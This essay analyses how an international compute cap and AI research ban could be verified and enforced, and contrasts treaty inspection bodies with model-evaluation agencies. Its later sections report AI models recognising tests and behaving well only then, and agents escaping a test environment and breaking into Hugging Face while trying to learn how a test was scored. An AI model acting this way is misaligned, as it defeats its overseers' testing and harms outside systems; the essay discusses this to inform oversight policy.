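For training runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, so they don't have to predict where a new method will lead. The draft doesn't say what would be on the list, but it would have to be long, because the draft's definition of training methods covers the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the way it splits up text, the selection and generation of data, and the division of work between chips.

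Suppose a team with a hidden cluster invents a procedure that halves the computing a model needs. The team would need many chips to benefit fully from it, and most of the world's chips would be in declared sites. Inspectors there would read the code before the run, and an unlisted procedure would be both a reason to refuse the run and evidence of banned research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers this check especially valuable for that reason, but acknowledges that it can't catch a team that both develops and trains its model on hidden chips.

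Training data is another weak point. Two training runs with identical code can produce very different models if one uses better data. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated data a developer may use, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. But methods for proving what data went into a model aren't ready for use.

### How many people matter

Research leaves fewer physical traces than training, so much of the checking would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. The last column below shows how many teams it would take to interview everyone once a year if each team held one interview per working day, or 220 a year.

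| Group | People | Interview teams |
|---|---|---|
| Staff critical to frontier development | Hundreds | 4 or fewer |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 23 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 320 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 4,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Impractical |

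Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by counting the names on six companies' reports about their models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and China's DeepSeek-V3. They counted 2,708 and nearly doubled that to allow for companies that don't publish such lists, including Anthropic and xAI. There is less evidence for "hundreds". David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. His estimate reflects whom an executive would hire, but many more people might make progress if they had enough time.

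In his 2026 paper, Scher considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable overall estimate. Inspectors could interview that many every year, but they would learn little from a well-prepared liar.

### Watching researchers and laboratories

Under the MIRI draft, each state needs an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental restricted discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, and track where they work. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* assigns the interviews and audits to its international agency instead.

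Employment records would help most against people who defy their own government. Inspectors would have reason to visit a specialist who leaves a known employer and has no visible new job, but a state running a secret project can give its staff convincing cover jobs. Scher and colleagues also propose incentives, citing the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills. A similar programme for AI researchers would also let inspectors know where many of them were.

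AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much deeper access, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with read-only access to messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use existing systems. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and prevent the agents from starting training runs.

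The inspectors would inevitably learn the companies' methods. AI Frontiers replies that governments can already steal these through hacking and insiders. That may settle the concern about trade secrets, but the inspectors' knowledge would still weaken a compute cap, because any method they take home reduces the computing their country needs to reach a given AI capability. To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data, most of which fail at the small scale on which much AI research takes place.

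### Twenty-eight methods

Scher's paper catalogues 28 methods for checking a research ban. He considers three possible violators: a secret state project, a known AI company that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources. Scher orders the methods within each group by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, without scoring them.

| Target | Methods | First in order | Last in order |
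|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled workplaces without personal devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Allowing only approved models |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secret |

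Five of the 28 measures aren't verification in the usual sense. For example, national leaders could publicly tell officials that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International search warrants, approved by a judge the host country had accepted, could uncover notes and experiment records. Scher ranks lie detectors near the bottom for effectiveness. The CIA and the National Security Agency require lie detector tests for all staff, but scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening.

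In declared organisations, an AI system would read all the code and report only apparent violations, so human inspectors wouldn't see the rest. The organisation would still have to prove to foreigners that the system had reviewed all its code, and inspectors would need confidence that nobody could trick the system and that it wouldn't sabotage the review. A simpler method is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way. Scher expects this method to fail against a highly competent adversary.

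Hardware research looks easier to police, because chip designers depend on a few factories and on specialised software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. These suppliers could refuse to work on forbidden designs, and inspectors could take finished chips apart to check their performance.

Inspectors could also test new models. If the treaty is holding back both computing and algorithms, an unexplained jump in ability suggests that someone is cheating. But this works only for models that inspectors can obtain, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Scher would treat a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

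#### Experiments too small to find

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could do that much computation in about 17 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

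However, many ideas that do well in small tests disappoint at larger scales, according to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing the training run uses. A covert team would therefore need larger experiments to find out which of its ideas work, and those are easier to detect. How much easier is uncertain, because there is no public agreement on how far a shortage of computing holds back frontier research.

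Making the research a crime would discourage many people even if detection were poor. Scher speculates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress is proportional to effort, ten years of illegal research at the 10% level would achieve as much as one year does now. On the older estimate, that would cut the computing needed for a given model to a third. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested in December 2025 that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computing needed to match an existing model, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10²² after the same decade, close to the bottom of the monitored range.

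### Nuclear secrets, genes and germs

American nuclear law is the strongest precedent for restricting knowledge itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless the government releases it. The Research Controls division would likewise decide day to day what counts as restricted. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule violates the right to free speech. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wrote a 2025 paper on the legal challenges that AI rules could face in the United States, including on free speech.

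Nuclear secrecy was also easier to maintain because a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas an AI researcher can test a forbidden idea on a few chips. Cryptography is probably a closer comparison because it consists of mathematics and software. Scher and colleagues note that the United States treated it as a military export until 1996 and put secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. Strong encryption software still spread around the world in the early 1990s.

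Biologists showed that researchers can also restrain themselves. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 the Asilomar conference in California replaced the pause with voluntary guidelines, which still prohibited the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. But the biologists could name the experiments they feared and expected to resume most of their work soon, while MIRI wants AI researchers to give up the central aim of their field, perhaps for decades.

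The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it, yet expanded a secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments strongly suspected that the programme existed, but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

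Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large secret AI effort. The Soviet case suggests that noticing one may take a long time, and that proving it exists may take longer. It also supports Scher's decision to put informants first, since a defector revealed what satellites could not. The MIRI draft would offer informants asylum and give inspectors some right of access, while the 1975 convention did neither. But Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, and an AI project might need only two or three.

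### Free inquiry and small teams

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as necessary to make a cap last. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but admit the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They suggest governments start with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

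The officials who draw the boundaries would determine whether the damage stays small. They would probably expand the restrictions over time, because banning a harmless project draws little criticism, while permitting an advance as important as the transformer could ruin the treaty. Scher warns that governments could use some of his methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that well-meaning governments could apply them badly.

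Scher and colleagues have a weaker answer to small covert teams. They admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They expect legal restrictions to hamper such a team severely, because it couldn't recruit openly, publish or raise money. That seems right for rogue academics, but a government can supply its own team with staff and money, even if the team can't publish.

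### When AI systems do the research

The estimates of how many researchers matter assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project now needs both experts and computing, but with sufficiently capable models it would need only computing. Inspectors would also lose evidence they could get from human researchers, who change jobs, attend conferences and sometimes seek asylum.

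Sixteen H100s could run about a thousand copies of an efficient model, far more than the number of people Luan would trust to build a frontier system. The copies wouldn't do the work of a thousand researchers, since the same chips would also have to run the experiments. Still, anyone hiding the project would have far fewer people to keep quiet.

Declared sites might become easier to check, because watching what an AI system writes raises fewer legal objections than watching a person. Scher also suggests preventing anyone from developing models that can do AI research. A treaty might limit programming code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and the rule would not stop people from using capable models they had already downloaded.

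AI systems make the table of researchers out of date even before they can work alone. An ordinary software engineer with a strong model can attempt work that once required a specialist from a leading company. The number of people worth watching then grows from about 5,000 towards tens of millions, too many for any inspection body to interview. At the same time, fewer people need to know about any one secret project.

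## Responding to a breach or a withdrawal

Detecting violations deters them only if a response follows in time. For most violations, the first response would be ordinary policing. If a company starts a run that exceeds the cap without its government's knowledge, the government can cut the power and prosecute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, would create the ISIA. It requires a state that discovers such a run to halt it, report it, and keep it from resuming until the agency approves. Responding is harder when the government itself ordered the run.

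### From a complaint to a finding

Under the MIRI draft, any party can raise a concern about another, copying the director-general and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help. The council may then have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection.

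Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for this process before acting alone, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A site with 100,000 H100s could also complete 43 runs at the draft's cap in five days.

If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include the use of force. The draft sets no deadline for the finding and doesn't specify which penalties apply to which breaches.

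Because the United States and China can each veto a finding, formal penalties would fall mainly on other countries. The ISIA treaty has the same steps and deadlines, but eight of its 15 council members could find the United States in violation and recommend action against it. They might lack the means to carry out that action.

*You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow, 2016) considers a similar enforcement problem for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, in which a permanent member of the UN Security Council breaks the treaty or protects an ally that did. The treaty would then either fail or depend on a self-appointed state launching a military strike in breach of international law. One remedy Koplow raises is to "contract around" the Council by agreeing on another procedure in advance.

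### Protective actions

Under the MIRI draft, any party may act on its own if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. This applies even if the target has not joined the agreement. The acting party may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize chips, or disable or destroy AI hardware by military force.

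Under the draft, these measures are a last resort. Except in an emergency, a party should first try other means, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical. The party may not use it to take territory or resources or to change a regime. The party must publicly state the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

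The council reviews each action only after it is taken, so a superpower's veto cannot prevent an attack. A superpower that attacks can, however, use its veto to block a formal finding against itself. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on false evidence, it could stop the council from finding the strike unjustified.

The legal threshold for a response is also low, because the draft treats any unauthorised run above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence, and such a run might cost only about a million dollars. Bombing a country over one such run would probably be disproportionate, but the government that wants to bomb would be the first to judge whether it is.

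Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They made it explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written clause can limit abuse. They also want to deter leaders who don't believe that superintelligence is dangerous and so see only the benefits of building it. Scher had already listed sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses in his 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

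### Milder terms

Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal contains no sanctions and no clause on the use of force. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. The proposal puts more weight on domestic emergency plans. Each state must have plans for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model, and must test them regularly. A hotline would connect national leaders. These provisions would help with a reckless company or a misunderstanding, but they give other parties few ways to respond to a government that cheats on purpose.

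*A Narrow Path* relies on international institutions to keep its national measures in force for 20 years, so those institutions would have to survive several changes of government in most democracies.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, each state is responsible for pausing a project that the AI safety institutes judge too risky. They rely more on rewards than on punishment, and consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising rewards. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. Robert Trager and colleagues propose applying this to AI by having certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

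Trade pressure is a suitable response to a country that depends on imported chips, but it works slowly. If chips last five years, a state that can't buy replacements loses about a fifth of its stock each year. It could finish a forbidden training run long before it lost most of its computing power.

### Breakout time

A state's breakout time (how long it would need to build forbidden AI) has to be long enough for the other parties to respond:

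breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes designing an AI pause in the same way. Governments would freeze AI far enough below a dangerous level that a rogue project would need two or three years to reach it. The essay defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. The target is longer than a year because an estimate of three years might turn out to be one, and governments may need a year to react.

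Progress also speeds up as models improve, since each one helps researchers build the next. A model 80% of the way to becoming dangerous might be harmless itself but still leave too little time to respond.

With today's hardware, a large country could do the computing for a superintelligence project faster than the other work. A government that took over a million H100s in its own data centres could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap, in 12 days, but with 10,000 it would need more than three years. The computing time therefore depends heavily on how many chips a state can seize. These figures are not estimates of breakout time, because the project would also need experiments and new ideas, and nobody knows whether 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough for superintelligence.

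| Measure | Effect on a state that breaks out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips in a few declared sites | Others can more easily watch, seize or destroy them | Large connected clusters are also the best places for a forbidden run |
| Limiting chip production | Fewer chips to take over in later years | Existing chips remain |
| Killswitches held by the rival | Chips stop on command | The owner may block the signal |
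| Licences from several states | Chips stop when the licence expires | The hardware must resist tampering by a government |
| Hosting chips in third countries | The host can confiscate or destroy them | Both superpowers must trust the host |
| Destroying chips and factories | Rebuilding might take a decade or more | The world loses the permitted uses too |

The MIRI draft requires the first measure but not the second, because it allows chip production to continue. Scher and colleagues mention killswitches, licences and hosting abroad as options for negotiators who worry about withdrawal.

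Licences look more robust than killswitches, because a chip that needs regular permission stops when its licence expires, even if its owner has cut it off from the outside world. The length of the licence limits how much computing the chip can do before then. With newly issued one-week licences, 100,000 H100s could perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before stopping. One-day licences would cut that to 8.6 × 10²⁴. To keep such a site below MIRI's cap, licences would have to expire in under three hours, and a brief network failure could then shut down a country's AI services. A rival could also withhold renewals during an unrelated crisis.

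Hosting chips abroad avoids the need for perfect hardware, since soldiers or police can cut the power. But the two owners must then trust the host, which could seize the chips for itself or give in to pressure from the stronger owner.

Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time most. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they think tracking and monitoring can work, but they accept that critics may find their draft too permissive on this point.

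*AI breakout time* adds the option of deleting existing models. If a pause allowed only a weaker model, it might allow twice as many chips for the same breakout time. Its author thought AI was then only one or two years from fully improving itself, which was less than the target, and leaned toward deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

By the essay's estimate, though, the best downloadable models were only six to eight months behind the private ones, so deleting the private ones would set a rogue project back by only about that long. Inspectors would also have trouble proving that a company had deleted every copy, and a copy on one hidden hard drive would be enough to undo the measure.

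### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft has no end date, but a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms control treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under Miotti's treaty.

During the 12 months, the departing state must also either move its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment out of the country to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. It must help inspectors confirm that it can no longer build dangerous AI. After it leaves, it remains subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find such demanding exit terms in earlier treaties.

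A small country might comply, because refusing could bring sanctions or an attack. The United States seems much less likely to comply. A president who withdrew from the treaty because China seemed to be cheating would have to give up America's AI chips when they seemed most necessary, under arrangements that China had a vote on. The draft doesn't specify whether a departing council member keeps its veto during the notice period. If departing members do keep it, the United States could reject every proposed destination for the chips.

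The record of the missile treaties suggests that a great power would instead respond to an alleged breach by ending the treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. Nobody bombed a missile factory or made either country surrender its weapons.

A restarted race may also be the most believable penalty for a Chinese or American breach of a compute cap. Fear of it could keep both governments in the agreement if they thought a race to superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It would do little to deter a government that expected to win. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

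### Would force work?

Critics of explicit force worry most about a war between nuclear powers. A cyberattack on the power supply of a Chinese data centre could look like the start of a larger attack, and a missile strike would be an attack on Chinese territory however it was explained. China would have promised not to retaliate against a justified action, but a government that had just broken the cap would be unlikely to keep that promise. Defenders can reply that a frightened government might attack with or without a treaty, and that inspectors would at least give it better evidence. This is a good argument for inspections, but it doesn't make a strike on a nuclear power any safer.

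The legal basis is also doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter, which the draft cites, recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about how far the right covers threats that have yet to appear. Parties to an AI agreement could consent to certain measures among themselves, but not on behalf of countries that never joined.

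Three nuclear and weapons disputes give some idea of how enforcement goes in practice.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, even though the country was no longer a party. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for holding a state to account after it leaves a treaty, but admit that the sanctions failed to stop the programme. Other governments had more than three years to respond before the test, so the case also shows that a long breakout time is useless if nobody will act. Attacking North Korea would have put Seoul at risk, because the city is within range of North Korean artillery. The comparison is weaker on supplies, because North Korea could mine its own uranium, while most countries that broke a compute cap would need foreign chips.

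Iraq had to accept UN inspectors after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. It obstructed them repeatedly, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors left just before the bombing and didn't return until November 2002. In March 2003, the United States led an invasion that it justified largely by claims about hidden weapons, but search teams later found no stockpiles. Using force can therefore end inspectors' access, and bad evidence can be used to justify a war. The MIRI draft would forbid invading a country to change its regime, but a country with a veto could block any finding that it had broken this rule. We can learn little from Iraq about coercing a superpower, because Iraq was a defeated country without nuclear weapons.

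Iran has faced most of the measures on MIRI's list. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of its centrifuges. Iran accepted limits in 2015, and the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined nine days later. The strikes show that governments will use force against a technology they fear even when no treaty clause permits it, and that such a conflict can stop short of a general war.

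The strikes on Iran also show that bombing can leave dangerous material unaccounted for. In the following months Iran restricted inspections, and the IAEA could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This problem would be worse with an AI programme. Bombs can wreck a data centre and interrupt a training run, but if the model is finished, a copy may already be in another city. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

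### Deterrence without a council

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would rely on the threat of sabotage. Under what it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each major power expects its rivals to disable any of its AI projects that seems likely to make it dominant. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. To make this more stable, governments would announce their escalation steps in advance and build data centres away from cities.

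This arrangement needs no vote, so no veto can block it, and states could adopt it without agreeing on a cap. It also allows AI development to continue, as long as nobody appears to be pulling far ahead.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but under mutual sabotage a government has to act before its rival succeeds, because a superintelligence might be able to prevent any response. Both sides therefore have a reason to strike early on uncertain evidence. They must also agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid for dominance, which is harder to measure than a number of FLOP. A government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and it might never notice a small one.

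The two approaches could be combined. The United States and China might keep inspectors in each other's largest data centres while leaving punishment to national governments. The inspectors could report that a suspicious building held no unexplained training run, so neither government would have to act on satellite images and guesswork alone.

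## How inspection bodies differ from agencies that test models

An inspection body's staff count chips, add up FLOP and look for undeclared sites. They can do most of their work without finding out whether any model is dangerous, because a run above the cap is a breach even if the resulting model is harmless. Governments that oversee AI today have mostly set up evaluation agencies instead, which are public bodies that test what AI models can do and how they behave.

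| | Inspection body | Evaluation agency |
|---|---|---|
| Examines | Chips, sites and planned training runs | Trained models |
| Acts | Before and during training | After training, usually before release |
| Checks the conduct of | States, and companies through them | Developers |
| Authority | Treaty | Agreements with companies, or national and EU law |
| Skills it needs most | Identifying hardware, reading training code, weighing intelligence | Getting a model to show everything it can do |
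| Fails if | It misses a forbidden run | It clears a dangerous model or blocks a harmless one |

If inspectors find 900 unregistered chips in a warehouse, a second team can recount them, but an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in a model can't be sure whether the model lacks it or the tests were too weak. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the comparison between AI and older arms control fails here. Chemical inspectors ask whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to ask whether an ability is dangerous. That describes an evaluation agency's work well, but much of the appeal of a compute cap is that the inspectors enforcing it can largely avoid that question.

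The same analysis contrasts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors, $80,000 to $130,000 a year, with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at frontier AI companies. This gap probably hurts an agency that tests models more than it hurts an inspection body. Testers who are worse than the developer at drawing out a model's abilities will underestimate what the model can do, whereas an electrician on a civil servant's salary can check a seal as well as anyone. An inspection body would still need some people who can read training code.

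Tests also go out of date faster than seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspectors' protocols from 1997 are still largely valid, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months.

In nuclear terms, an agency that tests models does safety work, while an inspection body does safeguards work. An inspection body would have to detect an army secretly training a model, which nobody expects an evaluation agency to do when the army is its own government's.

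### The testing bodies in late 2026

The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it statutory powers, so it tests models by agreement with their developers. Scholefield and colleagues quote the institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe.

The American agency, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Trump's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence". CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

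CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

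The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the government sees, for how long, or what result would make it object. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

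The EU AI Office has much stronger legal backing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, including by accessing their source code. It can also restrict or recall a model within the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement for these models. Developers must test models above the Act's "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and reduce the dangers. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems.

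These agencies also belong to an international network that started in 2024 with ten members. They compare methods and run joint tests, but the network can't order a company or government to do anything. China was not a founding member. A treaty between the United States and China therefore couldn't simply rely on the network for verification, even if testing were the right method.

### A general-purpose model at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

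Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the cap in the MIRI draft. The run would cost about $5 million and take roughly six days on 10,000 H100s.

Under the MIRI draft, the company may not train the model unless the technical body grants an exemption, which a general-purpose model is unlikely to get. Without one, the company loses only what it spent on planning, and nobody finds out what the model could have done.

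Under an evaluation regime, the company trains the model first. Testers then spend days or weeks asking it for help with pathogens, giving it hacking tasks and checking whether it misleads them. If they find a problem, the company adds safeguards and the testers try again. The company then puts the model on sale unless the testers have found something alarming that it can't fix.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about the same amount of computing, and the company let anyone download it in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. MIRI's cap would have prevented a model that many people use and has caused no catastrophe.

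Supporters of the cap can answer that algorithms have improved since then. If efficiency triples each year, the same run in December 2026 would match one of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025. And nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the Commission's recall power would be of little use if later tests found the model dangerous.

There is also no guarantee at present that this run would be tested if it were allowed. It uses half the computing at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so European law would not automatically require the safety tests. The British and American agencies would see the model only if the company offered it. For many runs that MIRI would ban, the alternative to a ban today is whatever testing the developer chooses to do.

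### A chemistry model at 10²³ FLOP

Suppose a small company spends about $100,000 on a model that designs drugs. It trains the model with 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's cap, on data about molecules and their effects on the body. The model is also good at designing nerve agents.

In a 2022 paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported changing their company's drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. The software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in less than six hours on an in-house server. Nobody made the molecules, and the researchers ran the experiment only because a conference on chemical and biological threats had invited them to speak.

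Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would probably approve the chemistry model after reviewing its code and data. The draft encourages work on drug discovery, the approved list covers training methods rather than subjects, and drug projects normally use toxicity data to avoid harming patients. If a checkpoint showed the dangerous skill, the technical body could order a pause. If the skill appeared only in tests of the finished model, the article on testing would let the technical body revise the treaty's limits, but it has no procedure for withdrawing the model. It would make little sense to lower the cap for everyone to stop one chemistry model.

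A chemistry benchmark might identify a dangerous model that produces only molecules, but someone would have to run it first. Evaluation agencies concentrate on large general-purpose models, and this kind of model might not count as general-purpose under the AI Act. It also might not fit a test made of written questions.

A worrying result would still need interpretation. Luca Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to intervene. Scholefield and colleagues cite his example of a randomised controlled trial to test whether people without expertise could create a biological weapon with a model's help. A trial of the chemistry model could use a harmless stand-in for the nerve agent. It would be far more convincing than a benchmark score, but could easily cost more than training the model did.

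So testing is the better tool for this model, though existing agencies might well miss it. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could keep the training run below 10²² FLOP, where the inspectors MIRI proposes wouldn't look either.

### What tests can't settle

Cap advocates don't need to show that testing is useless, only that it can't carry the decision to let a powerful model exist. One reason is statistical. If a model gives a dangerous response in a share *p* of attempts, the chance that testers see none in *n* independent attempts is:

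(1 − *p*)ⁿ

After 10,000 attempts without a dangerous response, testers can be 95% confident only that *p*, the probability of a dangerous response on each attempt, is below about 0.03%. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that result can't rule out up to about 30,000 dangerous responses daily, though the true number may be zero.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models can now recognise a test. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, only 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts are informative, and the limit on *p* rises to 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Testers can look for signs of recognition or make their tests more realistic, but they can't easily prove they have succeeded.

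Events in summer 2026 gave advocates of compute caps better evidence than any calculation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The auditor Anna August adds in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew. Anthropic then found intrusions by its own models.

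These models did harm while trying to game a test, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. An agency that examines finished models would have been too late even with perfect judgement. The episode supports Scher and colleagues' case for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. An evaluation advocate could reply that the break-in was not a catastrophe, and that people learned about the behaviour because someone was running tests. That reply works for models that can do only limited damage when they escape.

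Governments also have reason to distrust each other's tests. If CAISSI told China that an American model was safe, China would have to trust the test, the testers and the White House office they now report to. American officials would have at least as much reason to doubt a Chinese certificate. A suspicious government can more easily accept a count of chips, because its own inspectors can repeat it.

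### What a cap gets wrong

The case for evaluation starts from the harmless models that a cap forbids. How much they matter can be put in a rough formula. Suppose a run above the cap has a chance *p* of producing a dangerous model, and tests would catch that model with probability *d*. The harm if they miss it is *H*, and a harmless model is worth *B*. A ban is then better than testing only if:

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

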